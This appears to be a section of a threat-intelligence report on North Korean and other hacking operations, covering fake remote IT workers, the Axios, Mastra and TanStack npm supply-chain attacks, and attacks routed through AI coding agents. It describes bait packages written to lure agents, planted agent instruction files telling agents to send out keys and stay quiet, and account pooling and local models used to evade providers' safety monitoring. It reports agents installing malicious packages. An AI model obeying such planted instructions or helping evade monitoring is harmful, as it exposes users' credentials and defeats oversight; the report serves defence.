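A company needs checks on both the person and the laptop. If the operative appears on camera under a stolen name, a simple request may be enough to expose them. Rebholz, whose small AI security company interviewed a deepfake applicant, suggests asking candidates to turn off a virtual background or handle an object in the room (Monsanto (2026), in *An AI security company's tango with a deepfake applicant*). But if a paid American appears instead, the face is real and the identity may be too, so the employer has to notice that somebody else is operating the laptop. Nisos warns that security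 software has trouble detecting the remote-control hardware, although Huntress did find it.

References can also be faked. Microsoft recommends contacting them by phone or video, which exposes a reference who doesn't exist. To catch one operative vouching for another, the employer also has to find the former company's phone number independently. Microsoft has suspended 3,000 email accounts that North Korean workers created. The workers can open new ones, but an address with no history is a warning sign.

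Even a quick dismissal may come too late for a company with valuable research, because ten days is plenty of time to copy source code. Such a company also needs to limit what new remote employees can access and give them more access as it gets to know them, although this slows down honest new employees at first.

### What the checks cost honest applicants

Most warning signs also fit some honest people. A recent graduate may have a new email address and an empty LinkedIn page, and plenty of applicants use AI to polish a résumé. The share of flagged applicants who are honest depends on how common fake applicants are. If 10 of 1,000 applicants are fake, a check that flags 90% of the fakes and 5% of everyone else will flag nine fakes and about 50 honest people.

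Fake applicants make up a much larger share for some vacancies. Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told Axios that within 12 hours of one large client posting a job, more than 90% of the applicants were suspected North Korean workers. If 900 of 1,000 applicants were fake, the same check would flag 810 of them and only five of the 100 honest applicants. An employer can therefore use quick checks on everyone and save the intrusive ones for the few people about to receive an offer.

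Some quick checks take an honest applicant almost no effort. Harrison Leggio, who co-founded a cryptocurrency company, asks candidates to say something negative about Kim Jong Un before he arranges an interview, according to Fortune (2025). This might stop an operative who fears punishment, but it would not stop an American helper.

Identity documents are a harder problem, because honest applicants have good reason not to hand them over. Another Fortune article from 2025 describes a woman who thought she had got a job after an interview. She gave her name, identity document and bank details to a supposed HR employee and lost thousands of dollars.

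## Poisoned software packages: the Axios and Mastra compromises

The PolinRider attackers mostly poisoned whatever packages their victims maintained. In 2026, Sapphire Sleet seems instead to have chosen popular packages first and then deceived someone who could publish them. Its two best-documented attacks, on Axios in March and on Mastra in June, both involved a fake Microsoft Teams meeting. The Axios attack led to the group's code running in OpenAI's build pipeline, one of the clearest public cases of a state actor's malware running at a frontier lab.

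### Three hours of Axios

Axios, which fetches data from websites, has more than 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other packages depend on it, according to Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a monitoring software company.

The attackers deceived Axios's lead maintainer and gained access to the maintainer's computer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the maintainer's account of the deception, which involved impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Teams meeting.

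They published two malicious versions of Axios on 31 March 2026, the first at 00:21 UTC and the second at about 01:00, according to the maintainer's times in VPN Central's *Axios npm compromise traced to targeted social engineering attack, maintainer says*. Each version required a newly published package that imitated a popular cryptography library. Installing either version also installed the imitation, which downloaded a program that gave the attackers remote control of the computer. The program had variants for Windows, macOS and Linux. This happened even if nobody ran Axios, and many victims had probably never chosen to install it, because other packages install it automatically.

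The attackers also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and used it to delete reports of the malicious versions. According to Safety's *Axios NPM package has been compromised and is installing malware*, another collaborator tried to respond but lacked the rights to lock the account out and had to ask npm's staff for help. npm's staff removed the malicious versions about three hours after the first one appeared. The maintainer puts the removal at 03:15 UTC and Datadog at 03:25. Microsoft's later report on Mastra dates the Axios attack to April, probably by mistake, since the maintainer, Datadog and OpenAI all say 31 March.

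If Axios's downloads were spread evenly over the week, computers fetched it about 1.8 million times in those three hours. Many would have requested a specific older version, and it is unclear how many received a malicious version. SecurityWeek reports that Huntress found evidence of compromise on 135 machines, but Huntress can only see computers it monitors.

In July Amazon's cloud division, AWS, agreed with Microsoft (2026) that Sapphire Sleet was behind the attack, and linked the group with medium confidence to three other attacks on npm packages. In each case the group deceived the maintainer and published an update containing malicious code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AWS Blames North Korean Group for npm Supply Chain Attacks* (2026). Amazon thinks the March 2025 attack on a package called typo-crypto was a test run. The attacks on two much more popular packages, debug and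 chalk, affected about 10% of cloud environments within two hours.

Amazon based the link on the attackers' control servers, reused code and similar methods. The similar methods are the weakest evidence, because criminals also hide malware in scripts that run when a package is installed. If Amazon is right, the group had practised for a year before it attacked Axios.

### What ran at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that, during those three hours, an automated task in the company's process for signing Mac applications downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions of Axios. The task had access to the signing certificate for four products, including the ChatGPT desktop app and the coding agent Codex, and to the credentials for notarisation, a separate check by Apple that Mac software must pass before it will open normally.

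OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably didn't get the certificate. It cites when the malicious code ran, when the certificate was loaded into the task and the order of the steps, which suggest that the code never had access to the certificate. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. It found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software.

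OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers, and finding no evidence of theft doesn't prove that none took place. Its conclusion about the certificate is easier to trust than the rest, because misuse would probably have left a trace. By default, Macs would have blocked a fake ChatGPT app signed with the old certificate unless Apple had notarised it. OpenAI reviewed every notarisation under that certificate and found nothing unexpected. The review couldn't show whether the malware had read anything else the task could open, but OpenAI also hired an outside forensics firm to help investigate.

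Replacing the certificate took weeks. OpenAI stopped new notarisations under the old certificate but gave users until 8 May to update their apps, because revoking it immediately might have stopped people from installing genuine copies or opening them for the first time.

OpenAI blamed two faults in the task's configuration. First, the task identified one of its tools by a "floating tag", a label that can later point to different code, instead of by the fingerprint of one exact version. Second, OpenAI had set no minimum age for new packages, so the task accepted a release that was at most three hours old. Neither fault is unusual, and many companies with less to protect probably had both.

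### The attack on Mastra

Mastra is a toolkit for building AI agents. Its core package gets about 4 million downloads a month, according to *A Forgotten Contributor Account Compromised the Entire Mastra npm Package Scope* (Corneci, 2026), published by the security company Snyk. Corneci notes that computers with Mastra installed are especially likely to hold API keys for AI models, because an agent needs a model to run on.

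The attackers prepared for less than a day. Microsoft (2026) reports that at 07:05 UTC on 16 June they published a harmless copy of a popular date library under a similar name. At 01:01 the next morning they published a second version with malware in it. Within 20 minutes they were using a Mastra contributor's account to publish new versions of Mastra's packages, all of which required the fake date library. As with Axios, the malware ran as soon as somebody installed one of the packages.

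Microsoft noticed the attack because a person had published the new version of Mastra's main package to npm by hand, from an account with an anonymous email address. Mastra's build pipeline had published every earlier version. The only difference from the previous version was the fake date library, and Mastra's public source code had not changed. The account that published the fake library used the same email provider.

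Microsoft could notice all of these clues without finding or understanding the malware, and a program could check for most of them before any victim reported a problem. Microsoft's monitoring first recorded the poisoned main package at 01:28, eight minutes after it was published.

Counts of the affected packages vary. Microsoft reports more than 140. In its incident report, Mastra counted 116 packages published with the stolen credential, according to Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond*. The cloud security company Wiz also found 116, published within 27 minutes, and other security companies found between 141 and 145. The companies checked the registry at different times and didn't all count the same things. Some included the fake date library itself.

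Mastra realised what had happened at about 03:45 UTC, two and a half hours after the first malicious release. During the clean-up it temporarily lost access to some of its own packages. By 06:57 it had withdrawn nearly all the malicious versions and marked the six it couldn't withdraw as unsafe. Some of the malicious versions had been available for more than five hours by then, longer than the Axios versions.

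Removing the packages didn't clean the computers that had already installed them, because the malware copied itself elsewhere and restarted whenever the user logged in. It checked for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, as one would expect from Sapphire Sleet, but it could also run any program the attackers sent.

On some machines the attackers also installed a second backdoor, which Microsoft had seen Sapphire Sleet use in earlier campaigns. Microsoft relied heavily on this evidence when it attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence on 19 June. Corneci, writing before Microsoft's announcement, noted that the attack closely resembled the one on Axios but declined to name a culprit.

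### Whose account did they use?

According to Corneci, the compromise happened because Mastra forgot to remove a former contributor's publishing rights. The contributor's account had published some early test releases in late 2024 and early 2025, then stopped. npm doesn't cancel publishing rights when someone stops using them, so whoever took over the account could still publish to all of Mastra's packages.

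Mastra's incident report describes the break-in differently. Penligent's summary says that the account belonged to a current employee, who received a message from a LinkedIn account the attackers had already taken over. The employee joined a call and clicked on a suspicious link. Mastra (2026) describes the way in as "a fake Teams call". Mastra required its maintainers to confirm their logins with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, but its settings also accepted stored tokens, which need no second factor, and the attackers used one.

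Mastra is more likely to be right about whether the employee had left, since it knows who works for it. Corneci relied on the public registry, where an employee who has stopped publishing by hand looks the same as one who has left. First-day accounts of how attackers got in are often incomplete. On the day of the Axios attack, Willison (2026) guessed in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* that a publishing token had leaked, and only the maintainer's later account revealed the deception behind it.

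Corneci's advice still holds despite the correction. The account had apparently published nothing for more than a year, while Mastra's build pipeline handled publishing. Mastra could probably have removed the account's publishing rights without anyone noticing, whether or not its owner still worked there.

### TanStack: the build system as the way in

A larger attack, probably by criminals, came between the two North Korean ones. It hit TanStack, a family of packages for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

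The attackers got their own code to run in TanStack's build pipeline and took the short-lived credential that the pipeline uses for publishing. They didn't need to deceive a maintainer, and they stole no npm tokens, according to traeai's *Postmortem*, which reposts TanStack's account. Because the malicious versions came from TanStack's own pipeline, the check that exposed the Mastra attack would not have flagged them.

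The malware then spread by itself. By the next day it had reached at least 169 packages, including official ones from Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026).

Socket suspects TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the LiteLLM attack, of compromising TanStack, and links the compromise to a series of attacks that began in late April (heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*). One victim, the software company Grafana Labs, called its own case a "ransom incident" (*Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, 2026). Extortion also points towards criminals, but it is weaker evidence against North Korean involvement than against another state's, because North Korea's Moonstone Sleet has extorted companies too.

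The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), it got into a limited number of internal source code repositories that the two employees could open and took "limited credential material" from them. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, so the company replaced its certificates again. It had planned to cancel the previous Mac certificate on 8 May, three days before the attack.

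OpenAI again reported no evidence of harm to customer data or intellectual property, and no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials. This intrusion was still worse than the one in March, when the Axios malware ran in one automated task and probably got nothing of value. The TanStack malware reached source code and stole credentials.

After the Axios attack, OpenAI began gradually introducing a minimum age for new packages, software that checks where packages come from, and better protection for the credentials in its build pipeline. Six weeks later, the two employees' devices still hadn't received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. Gradual rollouts are normal because a faulty setting can stop every engineer from working, but the delay left laptops exposed that had access to the same kind of secrets as the pipeline.

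Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Infosecurity Magazine that knowing an attacker's likely techniques helps defenders, but knowing its country matters less. This is mostly right for keeping malware out, since a minimum package age works equally well against criminals and states. It is less convincing once the malware is inside a lab. The TanStack malware searched OpenAI's repositories for credentials, whereas an intelligence service with the same access might have wanted the code.

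### What each defence would have stopped

Companies that install packages can protect themselves by waiting before they accept new releases and by pinning exact versions. Projects that publish packages can restrict publishing to their build systems and remove unneeded permissions. The table shows how well these defences would have worked against the attacks as they happened, but attackers who faced them might have changed their methods.

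| Defence | Axios | Mastra | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting a day before installing new releases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Installing only versions fixed before the attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publishing only from the build system | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Removing unused publishing rights | No | Probably | No |

Waiting before installing new package releases works best because all three attacks came to light within hours. A one-day wait would have been enough to block the Mastra attack. Although the attackers first published a harmless version of the fake date library, that version was only about 18 hours old when the attack began.

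Malware in a new release may be discovered even if every company waits to install it, because researchers examine new releases. Microsoft spotted the Mastra attack from the publishing record, and devtake reports that TanStack learned of the attack on it from a third party. Companies that wait are therefore not relying only on less careful companies getting infected first.

Waiting to install new releases delays urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to let those through once somebody has checked them. Waiting also fails against malware that stays hidden for longer than the delay. The tampered program that let hackers into 3CX in 2022 went unnoticed for many months, so a delay of a day or even a week would not have helped.

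Fixing exact versions usually means keeping a lockfile, a saved list of the precise version of every package in a project. Corneci calls lockfiles the deciding factor in who was exposed to the Mastra attack. A project whose lockfile predated the attack would have kept installing the old, clean versions. But if an engineer or an automated tool updated the lockfile during the attack, it would have recorded the malicious version, and every colleague who installed from it would have got the same malware. A lockfile therefore works best with a waiting period, which keeps brand-new releases out of it.

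The same principle applies to the tools in a build pipeline. OpenAI used a floating tag instead of pinning a version, and engineers may be less used to pinning versions of these tools than of packages.

If a project allows publishing only from its build system, npm refuses releases from personal accounts, even when an attacker has the password. The build system proves its identity with a short-lived credential. Axios and Mastra had both already used this method, but neither had blocked releases from personal accounts. Willison found an open proposal for Axios to adopt the method, though Datadog reports that the last genuine release before the attack had come from the build system.

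Closing the older route would have stopped the Mastra attack as it happened, because the stolen token would have been useless. It might not have stopped the Axios attack, because those attackers also controlled the lead maintainer's GitHub account and could have tried to send their changes through the build system. The changes might then have appeared in the public source code, though, where others could have seen them.

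A build system can also attach provenance, a signed record of where a release was built, so that users can reject releases without it. Mastra's pipeline produced these records, but Mastra didn't require them, and the malicious versions had none. TanStack's malicious versions had valid records because TanStack's own pipeline published them. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security company CloudSEK linked the GHAPPIER campaign to another compromised package with valid provenance. Provenance is very useful when attackers publish from outside the pipeline, but it doesn't help when they have taken the pipeline over. OpenAI's minimum age for releases, rather than its new provenance checks, would probably have protected the two employees' devices.

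Removing unused rights would not have helped Axios, because the attackers deceived the lead maintainer, who was still active. Limiting rights too much is also dangerous. The collaborator who responded to the Axios attack had too few rights to lock the attackers out, and the malicious versions stayed up while npm's staff dealt with the request. A project needs as few people as possible who can publish, but more than one who can suspend an account. TanStack is reducing its number of maintainers from seven because any one maintainer's stolen credentials would have been enough to publish, although the May attackers didn't use any maintainer's credentials.

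Microsoft also recommends blocking the scripts that packages run during installation, which would have stopped both the Axios and Mastra malware from starting. Some legitimate packages need these scripts, so a company has to approve exceptions. Attackers can also avoid the defence by putting malware in code that runs when a program uses the package. Microsoft (2026) found malware of this kind in the AsyncAPI packages in July 2026.

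A company can also limit what malware does once it runs. Penligent suggests restricting build machines' internet connections, which would have kept the Mastra malware from downloading its main program. It also recommends keeping tasks that install packages separate from those that hold release credentials. OpenAI's signing task did both, which is why a compromised web library put the credentials used to sign its Mac apps at risk.

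Most of these measures depend on thousands of companies and volunteers changing their settings. GitHub, which runs npm, has proposed staged publishing, with a review period for new releases, devtake reports. If it works, everyone who uses npm would get some of the benefit of waiting without doing anything. But it wouldn't cover other registries. *Rust Supply Chain Attack Linked to North Korean Hackers* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in August North Korean hackers poisoned arrayref, a popular package for the Rust programming language, by the same means as Axios and Mastra. They published a new version that required an extra package, which fetched the malware.

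## Attacks that pass through AI coding agents

Attackers who poison a popular package such as Axios can rely on thousands of projects to install it automatically, but a new, unknown package is installed only if someone chooses it. When engineers work with an AI coding agent, the agent often makes that choice. The agent also usually runs commands with the permissions of the engineer who started it, so a program it installs may be able to open the same company source code and cloud accounts as the engineer.

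Two North Korean groups have exploited coding agents. Famous Chollima published software packages that seem designed to appeal to agents, and some agents installed them. Sapphire Sleet, which Google now calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, broke into cryptocurrency companies and changed the settings of their coding agents so that the agents downloaded malware.

### Why agents trust project files

Suppose a second engineer joins the team that builds the lunch page. The engineer's tools read files already in the project to install the right packages and run the tests, so work can start within minutes. If the team uses a coding agent, other files contain instructions for it, such as to show prices in euros and leave the vegetarian filter alone. Without these files, every engineer would have to repeat the instructions in every session. An agent that ignored the files would be much less useful, so companies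 design their agents to read project files and follow the instructions in them.

Whether this trust is justified depends on who can change the project. An agent cannot reliably tell whether a colleague or an intruder wrote an instruction, because instructions from both appear in the same file.

In *Beyond source code*, a Google article from May 2026, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra sort the relevant files into four groups: files that run commands when somebody opens or sets up a project, files that give the agent standing instructions, files that control which tools and outside services it may use, and extensions, which often have broad access to an engineer's files and passwords. Older programming tools mostly waited for a person to start an action, but an agent may read an instruction and carry it out as part of another task before the engineer has looked at it.

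Antivirus software is poor at catching malicious files of this kind because it mostly looks for known malicious code, and an instruction to an agent is ordinary text. The two Google researchers found one file that directed agents to send passwords and API keys to outsiders and to keep quiet about it. It had circulated for nearly two months without any antivirus program flagging it. Google sells the AI-based scanner that did flag it, so it has a reason to stress the weakness of older products. It also concedes that the risky instruction files it receives in growing numbers may not all be harmful.

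### PromptMink: packages written to appeal to agents

In April 2026 the security company ReversingLabs described a campaign it named PromptMink. According to *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months. Nearly all the packages were on npm, and most offered tools for cryptocurrency developers.

The attackers used bait packages and malicious packages. The bait packages contained no malware and worked at least partly as described. Each depended on many other packages, most of them well known and harmless but one or two malicious. When npm removed the first malicious package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and made the bait packages depend on it. The bait packages could stay on npm and keep building a reputation while the attackers replaced the malicious ones.

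Pezo thinks the bait may have been meant mainly for coding agents. There were many packages, each narrowly specialised, with documentation full of boasts about how well it did its job. An engineer might find these boasts tiresome, but they could persuade an agent looking for a package that fits its task exactly.

ReversingLabs found two cases in which an agent used the bait. The first became public in January 2026 on Moltbook, a website where AI agents post and reply to one another. A bot called Zora wrote that it had created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, and that one of the bait packages had a function it needed. Bots can make things up, but Zora's owner also commented on this publicly, which makes the account easier to believe.

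The second case is better documented. On 28 February, somebody added a bait package to an automated cryptocurrency trading program that was apparently written for a programming contest. The project's public history lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as a co-author of the change. The change allowed malware to run inside the program and steal the credentials that protected its user's money. It isn't clear whether anybody lost money.

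The history shows that Claude worked on the change, but not whether Claude found the package itself or a person suggested it. Pezo says the group's packages have deceived coding agents more successfully than humans. Two cases can't support that comparison, particularly since both came to light because somebody left a public record. They do show that agents installed the packages, and Zora explains why. The agent checked that the package did what was needed, as a hurried engineer would have done, but the malware was one step further away.

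The malware became more dangerous to companies outside cryptocurrency as the campaign went on. At first it searched for files that often contain passwords. In February 2026 the attackers added a way to log in to some victims' computers remotely, and in March they began copying whole projects, including the source code. Most source code is of little use to someone stealing cryptocurrency, though it may contain keys or details that would help them rob a trading program. If an agent at an AI company installed the same package, the attackers would receive part of the company's research, even if they weren't looking for it.

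Waiting a day before installing new releases would have stopped the Axios and Mastra attacks but done little against PromptMink. The first PromptMink package stayed on npm for 12 days after ReversingLabs began detecting it on 25 September 2025. Its replacement was still receiving new versions in March 2026, more than five months after its first release. Few people examine obscure packages, so malware in them can stay available longer than any waiting period a company would accept.

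### Who was behind PromptMink

ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, the group known for fake job interviews. Its evidence includes the hosting service and layout of the control servers, the focus on cryptocurrency developers, and the patience to develop one package for six months. The servers are the strongest evidence, because many criminals also target cryptocurrency developers and some of them are patient too.

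The attribution lacks reused malware, the evidence investigators usually value most. Pezo judges that the attackers wrote PromptMink from scratch with AI instead of extending the group's known tools. One package still contained an AI model's question about whether to disguise the documentation as well. As more attackers generate new malware for each campaign, investigators will have less old code to recognise and will rely more on the attackers' servers and habits.

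Panther, another security company, has since supported part of the case by confirming that PromptMink overlaps with Contagious Trader, a campaign that researchers had already linked to North Korea. It also found that the attackers continued after ReversingLabs exposed them, publishing nine new packages in the first eight days of May 2026. ReversingLabs had counted about as many in an average month, so the campaign had not slowed down, though the two companies may not have counted exactly the same set of packages.

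### Altered settings at cryptocurrency companies

Sapphire Sleet, which Google calls a "suspected" North Korean group, used coding agents once it was already inside the victim's network. Google Threat Intelligence Group published the case on 16 November 2026 in its quarterly report on AI and hacking. According to *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026), the report covers several intrusions at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe.

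The intrusions began much as the Axios and Mastra attacks did. Fake recruiters with AI-generated profile pictures invited people to an online meeting, where a web page prompted them to run a supposed repair program. Google's analysts think an AI model probably wrote the scripts that the program launched, according to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026). Google Cloud had earlier described a similar intrusion by the group, which involved a hijacked Telegram account, a fake Zoom meeting and, reportedly, an AI-generated video.

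The attackers then got into the companies' internal code repositories and altered the configuration file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When someone next started Claude Code in one of those repositories, it downloaded a backdoor that Google calls SOMBERMEME.

The attackers did not need a flaw in Claude Code to do this. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* that Anthropic, in its documentation, expects teams to store this file with the project so that everyone works with the same settings. Anyone who can change the project can therefore change how Claude Code behaves for everyone who uses it on that project. If 30 people on a project use Claude Code, one change can reach 30 computers. Tricking 30 people with fake meetings would take far longer, and one of them would probably raise the alarm.

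An intruder who can change a company's code could also hide malware in the product's code, but the configuration file probably has two advantages. Engineers review product code because mistakes there break the product, and they may pay much less attention to a configuration file for one of their tools. The configuration file also takes effect as soon as somebody starts work, whereas malware in the product runs only when somebody runs that part of the code.

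The attackers had also created GitHub access tokens, which let a program into an account without a password, and labelled them as belonging to Microsoft Copilot, a widely used AI assistant. An administrator might overlook an unfamiliar token with that label, expecting an AI assistant to have one.

Better judgement by the model would probably not have prevented this attack. According to Cornelißen, Claude Code can follow certain settings automatically when a session starts, before the model has considered anything. PromptMink, by contrast, depended on a model or its user making a bad choice, so a more careful model might have refused the package.

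Other companies can't easily check whether the same thing has happened to them. Cornelißen notes that Google didn't say exactly which kind of setting the attackers changed and published no technical indicators for detecting SOMBERMEME. A company can still search its project history for changes to agent settings that nobody on the team remembers making.

### How much of this is new

Hackers were abusing project files before they turned to coding agents. In Contagious Interview, fake interviewers sent applicants programming exercises in which the code editor's project files started malware, according to Security Alliance. Claude Code also follows instructions in project files, which gave Sapphire Sleet another program to abuse.

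The two techniques had begun to merge by March 2026. On March 19, someone submitted a suspicious file to VirusTotal, Google's service for checking files with many antivirus products. The file was part of a supposed coding challenge and was stored where Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor, keeps its settings. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found strong similarities between the material it led to and campaigns that investigators often attribute to North Korea. The file went undetected for several days.

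Sapphire Sleet's main change was to move the attack from exercises sent to job applicants to a company's own projects. An applicant has some reason to be suspicious of an exercise from a stranger, but an engineer has almost no reason to suspect the company's own project. The usual advice to avoid running code from strangers would not have protected the first victim's colleagues.

North Korean groups weren't the only ones to misuse agent files. The key-stealing instructions that went unnoticed for nearly two months were circulating by March 2026. Google's researchers linked them to attackers' growing interest in API keys but didn't name a group. The researchers also found two unrelated settings files that sent Claude Code's traffic through unknown intermediaries instead of directly to Anthropic. Such intermediaries can read an engineer's questions and source code, and could in principle send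 back tampered code. The company behind one intermediary had no legal identity that the researchers could verify and took payment only in cryptocurrency. Some engineers may have chosen such a service themselves because it was cheap.

In October 2026, attackers tampered with the official Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). The altered version sent out details of the user's computer and added a key that allowed remote logins, until a new release replaced it. PromptMink's malware adds the same kind of key, but so do many other attackers' tools, so the similarity is very weak evidence of who was responsible.

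PromptMink is the more original of the two North Korean techniques, although attackers have long published packages with misleading names and descriptions in the hope that an engineer would pick the wrong one. The important difference, according to Pezo, is that the attackers can test their bait in advance. A fake recruiter has only one chance to deceive a particular engineer and can't know beforehand what will make that person suspicious. Coding agents run on models that anyone can use, so attackers can see what an agent recommends before they publish anything.

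This could ease the labour shortage that limits North Korea's fake recruiters, because a package's documentation can influence every agent that reads it with no extra work by the attackers. But the same model may choose differently in another project, and its developer may replace it within months. PromptMink's operators were also publishing ten versions a week, which suggests that keeping the bait working still took considerable effort.

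## Stolen access to AI services and computing power

Many of the groups described so far use AI, and a subscription to a commercial model costs a government almost nothing. But the company running the model can close the account and see what the user types. This is how Google knew what APT45 was doing, and how Anthropic could study the Russian thefts from drone makers.

American sanctions forbid US companies to sell services to North Korea. Its hackers can still sign up under false names, and at least one North Korean group has used ChatGPT. But a US provider that recognises a North Korean user has to close the account, even if the user's requests were harmless.

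Hackers have three main ways around these obstacles. They can use accounts or API keys that don't lead back to them. They can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no provider is watching. They can also run such a model on computers they have broken into.

### Disposable accounts and stolen keys

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that state-backed groups and criminals were both seeking large-scale, anonymous access to paid AI models. Two of its examples are groups linked to China. One of them, UNC6201, tried to use a free program that automatically opens premium accounts, gets past bot checks, and immediately cancels the accounts. When the provider closes one account, the program can open another.

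UNC5673, which mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, used a program that pools several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Google warns that such programs can hide an individual user's activity from a provider's safety monitoring. If a hacker sends 1,000 questions about one company's network from one account, the provider may well notice, but 20 questions from each of 50 accounts look more like the activity of 50 separate users. But the pooling programs leave network traces of their own, which Google says providers can use to help disrupt them.

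Google doesn't say that either group stole its accounts. Criminals committed most of the documented thefts, and they have built a trade in AI access. The cloud security company Sysdig uses the term LLMjacking for running language models on somebody else's cloud account without permission, and dates the first published cases to mid-2024. In December 2025 and January 2026, decoy AI services recorded 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Pillar Security traced them to an organised business it named Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which found exposed AI services, checked that they worked and made money from the access.

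In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, described cases it had investigated. In some of them, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in one day (Sugue, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, 2026). Charges reached $1 million at some organisations (The Hacker News, *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million*, 2026).

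Demand for stolen access is growing. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Some password-stealing programs now also search for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain API keys in plain text.

Other thieves persuade programmers to hand over their keys. Makari's *Multiple JetBrains IDE plugins caught stealing AI keys* describes at least 15 add-ons for JetBrains' code editors that posed as AI coding assistants. Like PromptMink's bait packages, they worked as advertised, but they also sent the user's API key to the attacker. Programmers had installed them nearly 70,000 times, though some programmers probably never entered a key.

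In September 2026 Google described a server it had found exposed on the internet. The server ran Recon, a system that used AI agents to collect credentials. Recon later became a working dashboard for organising and testing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, according to CyberInsider. The secrets included API keys for cloud and AI services (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*). Neither account names the group responsible or gives the number of stolen AI keys, which could be far below 23,800.

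None of these reports identifies a state as a buyer of stolen access, but a state could easily be one. North Korea's fake IT workers already buy identities and accounts from brokers, and they could buy stolen AI accounts the same way. A buyer may not need an account at all. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a hacking toolkit that its sellers advertised as custom-made AI but that ran on public models, including Gemini. Hackers steal API keys to run such toolkits.

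### Kimsuky's models on its own computers

The North Korean espionage group Kimsuky has set up AI models that it can use without a provider. Genians, a South Korean security company, published the evidence in August 2026 after months of studying the servers that the group used to control and develop malware, manage stolen data and learn about AI.

Genians found three free programs for running models on one's own computer: Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. It also found keys that Ollama creates only when somebody first starts it, so the group had run the program as well as downloaded it. Somebody had set up a GPT4All feature that lets a model answer questions from a chosen collection of documents. A spy with 100,000 stolen emails could use this feature to find the dozen that mention a missile test. Genians couldn't show that the group had used it on stolen documents, but warned that the group could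 do so.

The group had also collected speech recognition software and a Korean tutorial on turning recordings into text, which would be useful for transcribing stolen phone calls. Genians found no large training datasets or retrained models, and judges that Kimsuky was still learning to build existing AI into its own tools. The headline of Reuters' *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026) therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that the group trained its own model.

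The evidence that this was Kimsuky is fairly good. The attackers disguised files the same way as in an earlier campaign that researchers had attributed to the group. The typist also used North Korean spellings and kept them after repeated corrections, so the spellings probably weren't accidental.

According to Genians, a state group would find local models attractive because its conversations with them never reach an outside company. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* adds that providers can track and close accounts. Both explanations are plausible, but they are inferred from what the software does, since nobody has published the group's own reasons.

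Kimsuky kept using commercial AI services. One of its operators wrote a question in Korean about how to turn off a reporting feature in Microsoft Defender, translated it into English with Google Translate and pasted it into ChatGPT. The group also had several Cursor installers, as well as software for connecting its own programs to OpenAI's models.

This looks like a sensible division of labour. An office administrator might ask the same question about Defender, so it reveals little, while a collection of stolen documents would reveal a great deal. A model that runs on an ordinary computer is also usually weaker than the best commercial ones, which is a reason to keep using both. But the operators may have been less careful than this suggests. One of them also wrote a polite request to search some material for cryptocurrency wallet details and Gmail passwords, though Genians couldn't establish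 whether the operator sent it to an AI service.

Genians could see all this only because Kimsuky did its AI experiments on the servers it used for attacks. A group that kept the two apart would leave much less evidence, so more groups are probably running their own models than researchers have found.

### Models on a victim's computers

Running a large model takes expensive chips called GPUs, so a hacking group may prefer to use someone else's. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google reported in September that hackers had installed open-weight models in cloud environments they had breached. This kept their prompts away from the monitoring on commercial services.

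Google suspects that the hackers were UNC6508, a Chinese-linked espionage group that has also targeted AI research. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google has traced the group's attacks on North American research organisations back to 2023, and that some intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year. Because UNC6508's link to the models is only suspected, this is weaker evidence of state activity than the Kimsuky case.

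A research organisation is a good place for a hacker to hide a model because it already uses a lot of computing power. Suppose a university department's cloud bill is normally between $40,000 and $60,000 a month. An extra $3,000 for the hacker's model would probably go unnoticed, but it would stand out on the bill of a dentist who normally pays $200. An AI developer spends far more on computing than the department, so a hidden model might be even harder to notice there.

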